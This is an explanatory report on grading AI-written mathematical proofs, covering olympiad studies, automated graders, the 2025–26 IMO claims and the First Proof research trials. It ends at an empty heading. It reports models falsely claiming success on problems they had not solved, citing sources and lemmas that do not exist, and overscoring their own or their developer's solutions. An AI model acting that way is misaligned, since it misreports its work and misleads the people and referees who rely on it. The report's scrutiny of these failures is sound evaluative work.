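In one attempt, QwQ did correctly state that k could be any even number. It then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and boxed only the number 2. QwQ's four attempts earned no points either, so a correct answer earned no credit without an acceptable proof.

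### How the proofs failed

The graders recorded the first serious mistake in each solution and assigned it to one of four types. The most common type was faulty logic. On Problem 2, Claude 3.7 showed that one quantity was zero and then wrote that "continuing this logic" made a whole list of quantities zero. OpenAI's o3-mini often called a step trivial when the proof depended on it.

Some solutions relied on unjustified assumptions. In the geometry problem, o3-mini assumed without saying so that a point lay outside a certain circle, which is false. Other solutions used a strategy that could not work, an error type that the study labels "creativity". Problem 3 describes a game between Alice and Bob, and most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. Models often repeated the same failed approach in all four attempts. The last type, mistakes in algebra or arithmetic,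 was less common, though the original R1 made more of them than the other models.

Petrov and colleagues trace several odd habits to the way developers train these models. A program can easily check a numerical answer against a key, so developers reward models for correct final answers and usually tell them to put the answer in a box. Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof in a box. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ended a muddled attempt at Problem 6 with "The final answer is Yes", although the problem asked for a proof, not a yes-or-no answer.

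Training of this kind may also encourage guessing from patterns. A model that checks a few small cases and guesses the rest will often get the right number and be rewarded for it. On Problem 2, Flash Thinking examined a single family of polynomials, with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and drew a conclusion about all polynomials. The study did not retrain any models to test this explanation, but the gap between finding correct answers and proving them is well documented. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as the correct final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

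Gemini 2.5 Pro also invented sources. All four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. A grader who accepted a citation in place of a proof would have given credit for a lemma that might be false.

According to the first version of the study, every model claimed to have solved every problem. The workshop version records two exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, and those who are stuck tend to leave the page unfinished. Davis and Marcus considered the models' false claims of success more worrying than their low scores. They describe an AI researcher who disputed the results by posting o3's proof of Problem 2, which was also invalid.

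Dekoninck and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions they analysed, only 114 contained an admission of failure, and 109 of those came from o3.

### Could a model do the grading?

Petrov and colleagues also asked three models to mark the solutions. Each received the rubric, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. These are the average totals out of 42, with OpenAI's four models first:

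| Author of the solutions | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
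| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own solutions more than 20 times the human mark and put QwQ, one of the weakest models, in first place. The marks from o4-mini were much closer to the human ones, but on average it gave solutions from OpenAI's models about 8.5 points too many, compared with about 2.8 for other companies' models.

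Automated graders soon improved. Dekoninck and colleagues found that on the simpler task of judging whether a proof is correct, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched human labels 89.3% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. The four models they tested as both provers and graders were mostly worse at judging their own proofs than other models', which is a reason not to rely on a model's check of its own work.

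Partial credit is harder, and the rubric makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues found that o3, without a rubric or reference solution, overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one faulty Putnam proof 7 points without those materials and 1 point with them. Their best automated grader, which used both and combined several runs, still differed from the experts' score by more than one point in about 23% of cases. It gave some solutions too much credit because they had the structure the rubric described, even though their central claim was false. It was also sometimes too harsh, for instance when a model made a false start and then gave a correct proof.

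Averages can make an automated grader look better than it is, because errors on individual proofs can cancel out. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automated and human marks on 840 solutions by 14 models. The models' average automated and human marks correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper recommends using the automated grader alongside human graders when the mark on a particular proof matters.

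By 2026 cost was less of an obstacle. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reported that the best cheap open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched leading models on pass-or-fail decisions at 1 to 10% of the cost. *Beyond Benchmarks* partly automated its marking of the 2026 USAMO solutions. But *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) still treats expert human grading as the gold standard. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on USAMO 2025 solutions and found that none agreed with the human marks as closely as two human experts agreed with each other.

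### How often human graders agree

Human marks are the standard for judging automated graders, but people make mistakes too. The largest test of this is the Open Proof Corpus, for which 13 graders marked 5,062 AI-written proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect in four weeks. About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Since 43% of the proofs were correct, two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time.

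Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often one grader is wrong. Suppose that each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p of about 5%. The assumption of independence is doubtful for proofs. A well-hidden error can fool both graders, who then agree on the wrong verdict, so the true error rate may be higher.

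Agreement on an exact mark is much lower. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct USAMO 2025 solutions, and two experts marked the 48 results from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time. Their marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time and within two points 94% of the time. Ma and colleagues had two experts mark 41% of their 435 AI-written proofs, and these marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Agreement was similar on the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), where graders using a scale from 0 to 3 chose the same mark 56.2% of the time.

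Graders disagree for two main reasons. They may see the same gap but differ on how many points to deduct for it, or one of them may miss an error. Clearer rubrics and discussion help with the first kind of disagreement, which matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the proof works. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus were of the second kind, and clearer instructions could not have prevented them. A second reader can help if the two compare their reasons.

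Time limits how much a grader can catch. If the 13 graders of the Open Proof Corpus had worked full time and shared the proofs equally, each would have marked about 21 a day, spending a little over 20 minutes on each proof, whereas a journal referee spends hours on a paper. To speed up the work, the team gave graders an AI-written list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. The graders said this made them faster and more accurate, and their rate of agreement with the model that wrote the lists did not change significantly. Checking individual steps takes much longer. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of whether AI can find the faulty step in a solution, required more than 500 hours of human work to label the steps.

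The Open Proof Corpus counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, so a proof labelled correct can contain a small calculation error or a missed special case that is easy to repair. That standard is sensible for measuring a model's ability, but somebody still has to repair the proof if other people will build on the theorem.

The effect of a 5% error rate also depends heavily on how many of the proofs are correct. Suppose a grader reads 100 proofs, of which five are correct, and is equally likely to misjudge a correct proof and an incorrect one. The grader will accept about five correct proofs and about five incorrect ones, so about half of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If two graders whose mistakes are independent must both accept a proof, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong falls to about 5%.

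## Choosing the graders: the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The researchers who graded the USAMO solutions had not built any of the models they were marking. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its own model had scored 35 points out of 42 at that year's IMO, exactly enough for a gold medal. MathArena, an academic project involving some of the USAMO researchers, gave the same six problems to publicly available models, and the best averaged 16 points.

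The companies' experimental models were probably stronger, which would explain part of the gap. But the three scores also came from different graders, who used different marking schemes on solutions selected in different ways.

### How the IMO marks its students

The 2025 IMO brought 630 students to Australia's Sunshine Coast. On each of two days they had four and a half hours to solve three problems, each marked out of seven, as at the USAMO. The graders, whom the IMO calls coordinators, work in teams, one for each problem. Evan Chen (2025), who coordinated Problem 3 that year, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators first solve the problem and write a marking scheme before they see any student's work. They and the leader of each national team then read the solutions separately and meet to agree on the marks. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, while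 the coordinators try to treat every country alike. Several times, Chen had to call over the head of his grading team to assure a leader that the scheme was as strict as he had said.

The IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential, so a company can't apply them on its own. In 2024 two former gold medallists, Tim Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked Google DeepMind's solutions using the same criteria as for the contestants. They awarded 28 points, one short of gold, according to Scientific American.

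Myers described what a fair test would need in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users that began about two weeks before the contest. Coordinators who had marked students' answers to a problem should also mark the AI's. If the AI made many attempts, it should choose which to submit, rather than have people pick the best of 100. Developers who wanted such marking had to approach the organisers well in advance.

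### Three scores, three sets of graders

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the model worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. The company had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO problems.

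Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose model, which had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. The model solved the first five problems and did not answer the sixth. Google's model also earned its 35 points on five problems.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested six models that anyone could use. The three arrangements differed as follows:

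| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists for each proof, hired by OpenAI | Two independent judges for each solution |
| Marking scheme | The criteria used for students, according to the company | None named; the official scheme was confidential | Its own, designed to resemble the official one |
| Did the graders know that an AI was the author? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Yes, but not which model |
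| Attempts | Many lines of reasoning in parallel, number undisclosed | Parallel computation, amount undisclosed | Four submissions per problem, each the best of 32 |
| Published | Solutions | Unedited solutions | Solutions, marks and judges' comments |
| Score out of 42 | 35 | 35 | 2.9 to 16.0 |

Only MathArena disclosed how it selected solutions. Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and compared them in pairs, keeping the better of each pair until one proof remained. Each model made four submissions for each of the six problems, so it wrote 768 proofs in all. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 16.0 points, or 38%, at a cost of about $200. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 13.3, then OpenAI's o3 with 7.0 and o4-mini with 6.0, xAI's Grok 4 with 5.0, and a May update of DeepSeek's R1 with 2.9. A bronze medal required 19 points. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its score is slightly weaker evidence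 than the others.

One of MathArena's judges also looked at some of the proofs the models had discarded. Many were very weak, and the judge estimated that scores would have been below 10% without selection. This is a rough estimate from a partial reading, but it suggests that selection can raise a score several-fold. The number of attempts behind the two scores of 35 therefore matters a great deal, and neither company has published it.

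### What the confirmations covered

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and said that the graders found the solutions clear. But in a closing-day statement he said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge the same limit at the end of their announcement.

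Some graders objected even to the phrase "officially graded". In the blog post *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who worked on the problems and the grading, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through the IMO's full process. Another coordinator, in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, points out that students' marks also depend on discussion with team leaders and other coordinators. Neither writer names Google DeepMind. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence for the score, but it doesn't show how many coordinators read the proofs or how they settled the marks.

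OpenAI had no such confirmation. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators had assessed its solutions. Alexander Wei, who led the project, wrote in the announcement that three former medallists had graded each proof independently and that the company had finalised the scores "after unanimous consensus". He added in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that the medallists came from outside the company and that OpenAI had hired them.

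These two accounts agree, but they leave out the marks the medallists gave before reaching consensus. The evidence is stronger if all three gave full marks at once than if two of them talked the third out of an objection.

The missing marking scheme matters because OpenAI's score of 35, seven points on each of five problems, was the minimum for gold. Losing a single point would have reduced it to silver. Former medallists can judge whether a proof works, but they could not know which small omissions would lose a point under that year's confidential schemes. OpenAI's evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that its model solved five problems than for the claim that it earned a gold medal.

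The best evidence that the five solutions are correct is that OpenAI published them. A reader who went through three of them wrote in the comments under the coordinator's post that all three would probably earn full marks. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) is sceptical about the result's importance but accepts that both companies' models solved the five problems without a logical gap.

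### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its result on July 19, which sragavan99 says was within an hour of the medal ceremony. Myers spoke to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, at the closing party and, with her permission, reported that the jury and coordinators generally considered it rude to announce AI results so soon, when attention should be on the students. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week.

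Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a member of the IMO's board had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. He also said that OpenAI had not taken part officially because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language and nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version of the contest. The IMO had invited it to a version in Lean about two months earlier, which it declined. Google DeepMind announced its result on July 21. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company had respected the board's original request to wait for independent verification, and that it now had permission to publish.

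The argument was mostly about courtesy, but the rush also affected the grading. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. sragavan99 attributes this to the early announcement. A grader marking a proof at a dinner has no colleagues to consult and little time to look for a gap.

### Why a hard-to-read proof costs more to grade

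Dolinar described Google DeepMind's solutions as clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Wei called the style of OpenAI's solutions "a little atrocious".

The problem concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is at most cn for every such f and every n, and the answer is 4. In the usual solution, the solver shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p, and then shows that in the second case f(n) is always a power of 2.

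Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r in the condition shows that f(n) divides r^n − f(r)^f(n), which equals r^n − 1 because f(r) = 1. Since r divides f(n), it also divides r^n − 1. But r divides r^n, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. Therefore no odd prime divides f(n), and f(n) must be a power of 2.

OpenAI's model gave the same argument in clipped notes, ending "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot. So indeed". It used its own labels, such as "Obs O", for earlier facts. It also derived that r divides n, which the argument never uses. A grader has to look up the labels, supply the missing words and decide whether the unused fact is harmless or belongs to a step the model left out. The logic is sound, but confirming that takes longer than reading the version above, and some of the model's proofs are five or ten pages long.

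An unusual approach also takes more work to grade than an unusual style. A clean proof that follows the expected approach is quick to mark because the coordinators already know where it can fail. If the proof is messy and takes a different approach, they have to establish whether it works and, if a step is missing, agree on how many points to deduct. One participant in the Lean discussion could not understand OpenAI's proofs and worried that the score would depend "on how charitable the grader is". Jiang, who skimmed some of them, liked their brevity and found the mathematics fairly clear, but did not check them.

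OpenAI considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs before posting them, but posted the originals for transparency. Although this made readers' work harder, it was the right choice for checking the score, because a rewrite can repair a gap without anyone noticing, or introduce a new one. Readers would then be grading a different proof from the one the medallists marked.

### Easy problems and unequal conditions

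Epoch AI argues that the gold-level scores revealed little about new abilities because of the problems that happened to come up. It uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, on which the easiest of the six problems scores 5 and the hardest 50:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

An IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 IMO had only one, Problem 6, which neither company's model solved. Google DeepMind's systems had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO. The five problems the models solved in July were all easier than these. Chen solved Problem 3 in about an hour and realised that the medal boundaries would be high.

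The objection is convincing about peak ability, but the scores were still evidence of reliability. Each model submitted one solution to each of five problems, and all five were complete. Only 26 of the 630 students scored more than 35 on the same easy set of problems. OpenAI's model also declined to answer Problem 6, which was progress because the models in the USAMO study earlier that year had routinely presented wrong proofs as finished.

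A second objection is that the models and the students did not work under equal conditions. Terence Tao compared the companies' methods to changing the rules for a team of students. The students' results would improve greatly, he argued, if they could work on a problem together, or if their team leader could submit only the best of six solutions or quietly withdraw the team after a bad day. Writing in Scientific American, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point about selection.

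A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points in MathArena's test, but Epoch AI notes that a professor at UCLA reported getting gold-medal performance from it without further training. The professor used a more elaborate system of prompts. According to a comment under the coordinator's post, the prompts for the first two problems also suggested induction and analytic geometry, help that no student receives.

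Parallel attempts are a fair way to find out whether a system can solve a problem. But they undermine comparisons with students, who get one attempt, and comparisons between companies that may have spent very different amounts. A medal is this kind of comparison, and Chen considers it more distracting than helpful.

In the Lean discussion, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London raised a different doubt, about whether success at the IMO indicates an ability to do research. When he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. AI systems have since produced their own research, including the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but a contest score alone was weak evidence that they would.

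### The perfect scores of July 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies each announced a full score of 42 points at the IMO in Shanghai. Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation, according to 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a company announcement on a Chinese news portal. The announcement quotes Dolinar's confirmation that Huawei's solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". It mentions a strict review but does not identify the graders or their marking scheme.

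*华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's 2026 entry as an agent built for contests that could use outside tools for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures. Students have neither tool, and OpenAI's model worked without any in 2025.

Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 points. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports the score without saying who awarded it. The company promised to release the model openly, which would let others test it on new problems. Until Xiaohongshu identifies its graders, its score has less support than Huawei's.

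Once several systems score 42, an olympiad can no longer rank them or measure their improvement. Human grading of solutions to new olympiad problems can still measure how reliably a model writes complete proofs, how easily people can follow them, and whether a smaller or cheaper model can do the same. The 2026 result is interesting partly because dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family.

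The problems have to be new. Balunovic and colleagues found that most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, than their 2025 results would predict, probably because the older problems were in their training data. LLM Stats' online leaderboard, *IMO 2025*, still uses the 2025 problems. Two AI models mark each solution against a rubric written by experts, and the lower mark counts. MiniMax M3 scored 35 there, the same total that made headlines in July 2025. But the problems and many solutions have been public since then, and no person marked MiniMax M3's proofs, so the two scores are not equivalent.

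### What to ask about an announced score

A reader who sees a company announce a contest score should look for answers to these questions:

- Who graded the solutions, and who chose and paid the graders?
- Did they use the contest's own marking scheme? This matters most when the total includes partial credit or falls on a medal boundary.
- How many attempts did the system make, and did the system or a person choose which to submit?
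- What help did it have, including tools, hints, extra time and people who reworded the problems?
- Did the company commit to publishing the result before it knew the score? As with the Erdős problems, failures otherwise tend to go unreported.
- Did the company publish every solution exactly as the graders saw it? If so, other mathematicians can mark the solutions themselves, which makes up for much of the doubt about the original graders. They still can't tell how many failed attempts the company discarded.

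## Refereeing AI proofs of research problems

A referee of a research proof has no marking scheme, unlike the IMO's coordinators, and few people may know the field well enough to write one. The referee has to judge the argument, look up the theorems it uses from other papers, and advise the editor to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. For a typical proof this takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Most of that time must be waiting, since the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed put the reading at eight to ten hours.

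Referees skim whatever looks plausible, so they most easily miss errors in steps that the author presents as routine or as quoted from someone else's paper. Two events in 2026 tested how well this way of reading works for AI proofs. A group of mathematicians ran a series of trials called First Proof, whose later rounds had paid referees and a few dozen short solutions. Then, in October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in one day.

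### The first round of First Proof

First Proof tests AI on problems from research mathematics. In February 2026 its organisers posted ten lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove a larger one. The mathematicians who supplied them had proofs but had not published them, so no model could find the answers online, as the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* explains. Companies and the public had a week to attempt the problems.

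The organisers did not grade the answers or verify that the AI systems had worked without human help. Participants discussed the proofs on an online forum and reached an informal consensus. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the project, warns that ten questions are too few to count as a benchmark.

OpenAI (2026) published ten proof attempts on February 14. It first believed that its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct and said that several more were still under review. Even with research mathematicians on staff, OpenAI misjudged one of its own model's proofs, which is a good argument for using outside referees.

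### How the second round kept its problems secret

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and three other mathematicians ran the second round as a formal test from March to June 2026, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. The organizers asked mathematicians for problems from their own research that needed an unusual idea and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor wrote down in advance how the proof worked, what was new in it and how hard it had been to find. One problem had taken a few hours to solve, and another four to five months. An outside expert refereed each human proof before the test.

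The proofs were kept off the internet, but an AI company may also store what people type into its models, so contributors agreed to discuss their problems with AI systems only through a service that retained no data. They also agreed not to work for AI companies, or advise them, from March to September. In late April they used the service to try their problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates after models' responses showed that the answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.

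This screening was necessary, but it makes the scores harder to generalise because the test contained only problems that systems closely related to those being tested had failed to solve in half an hour. An ordinary lemma from a mathematician's current work would probably be easier.

### The systems and the referees

First Proof ran every system itself, so it knew what instructions each had received and could be nearly certain that no human had helped the systems. It accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems, 24 hours to finish, and up to 12 pages for each solution.

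OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The other three entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, have it criticise its own work and prompt it to keep working. ProofCouncil came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that included Tim Gehrunger and Liam Price. It relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but could also call models from Google and Anthropic. UCLA's harness, whose principal investigators included Terence Tao, also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

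The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and gave each some research funding for the work. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 and read solutions labelled only with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point but had to make their own judgements. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and the editors then turned their reports into a single verdict.

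First Proof used unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic to help pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions. The verdicts are still much stronger evidence than the marks OpenAI announced for its IMO solutions in 2025, because the referees did not know whose work they were reading and First Proof published every solution, report and log.

Instead of using a marking scheme, referees gave each proof one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The difficult distinction was between minor and major revisions. A gap was minor if a mathematician in the field would repair it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written and lacked many citations.

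### The second-round scores

The four systems produced 39 solutions, and 17 of them earned one of the top two verdicts:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil received only nine verdicts because repeated errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer to problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, so ProofCouncil probably would have too. Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run, so its low score may understate its ability.

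At least one of four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this figure combines the systems' best results and is not a 70% score for any one system. A mathematician who doesn't know which system to believe can't use the combined figure, because someone would first have to read all four answers and pick out the correct one.

### A question without a complete answer

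Problem 3 shows what referees have to decide when there is no answer key. It involves non-negative weights that add up to 1, each with its own biased coin that lands heads with probability p. The total of the weights whose coins land heads is p on average. The task is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Some values of p are easy to rule out. If p is between 1/2 and 1, two weights of 1/2 are enough. The total reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², and this is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, three weights of 1/3 are enough. At least two coins must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, and this is less than p throughout the range. At p = 0.4, for example, it is 0.352.

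The inequality does hold if p = 1/k for a whole number k. If each weight is put into one of k boxes at random, it lands in any given box with probability 1/k, just as if a coin had landed heads. The contents of the boxes add up to 1, so at least one box contains 1/k or more. The boxes are equally likely to contain that much, so each does with probability at least 1/k.

The inequality is much harder to prove for most values of p below 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a partly proved conjecture that is almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving the inequality for every p up to 1/3 may be as hard as proving that conjecture.

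ProofCouncil found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p = 1/k. It also proved the inequality for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be new. It missed the link to the conjecture, so its theorem neither included the contributors' result nor followed from it. The referees still judged the mathematics correct and asked only for minor revisions.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness appeared to settle every value of p, but both relied on lemmas that the referees could not find in the cited papers. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a version of a conjecture that is still open. The referees rejected both solutions. Grading the three systems by how much of the question they claimed to answer would have ranked them in the wrong order.

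### What the referees said about reading AI proofs

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions gave great detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest one. In problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution covered easy material at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. This can mislead a referee who checks only parts of a paper, because several pages of careful, correct algebra make the next claim look trustworthy.

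False citations were harder to spot than faulty algebra. In problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the required result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper does not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. In problem 5, ChatGPT cited a real result but misstated it as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem, and according to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

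Some gaps created a lot of work for the referees. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, then debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. A referee of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

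Correct proofs could also be tiring to check. All three referees accepted the UCLA harness's solution to problem 6, but one found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because the technical arguments were intertwined without explanation. The same harness's solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it.

The solutions to Problem 2 from ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness also closely followed a published argument by Richard Schwartz, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing him. The problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Schwartz had answered. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper at once if a person had submitted it, but they still gave both solutions "minor revisions" because the rules put correctness first.

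All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result. But Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the round's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

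### Penalties for wrong proofs

In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers penalised systems for wasting referees' time. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University and scored correctness from −1 to 1. A system that submitted nothing received zero, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees scored exposition and credit to earlier work separately, so a missing citation no longer affected the judgement of the mathematics.

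*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, correctly solved nine of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, and MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Siege, an Anthropic harness, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

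First Proof (2026) reports costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, both well below the June figures. Writing improved less than correctness. Referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof's announcement reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if the June total includes problem 6, for which it submitted nothing. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, nine correct solutions out of ten is strong evidence that the best system had become more reliable, especially because contributors' proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

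### OpenAI's release of October 6

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts while First Proof was preparing to referee fewer than 50 solutions. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of results and said its internal model had tried about 4,000 problems. By that count, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

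OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that some of the others might have problems. On October 7, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. Referees normally treat a paper's citations as settled, but these two papers relied on work that had been checked no more thoroughly than they had.

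Published figures for the release depend on the date and on what was counted. By October 8, when 719 manuscripts remained in the release, OpenAI had formalized 300 main results and revised more than a dozen manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The widely quoted figure of 42% formalized in Lean is 300 of the 719 manuscripts, not a share of the 372 families. On October 10, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs. By late November, news reports referred to 377 results, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

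Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, were withdrawn or repaired. Leech and colleagues reasonably consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But the low figure is not yet good evidence of quality, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release closely in four days.

### How many hours of refereeing?

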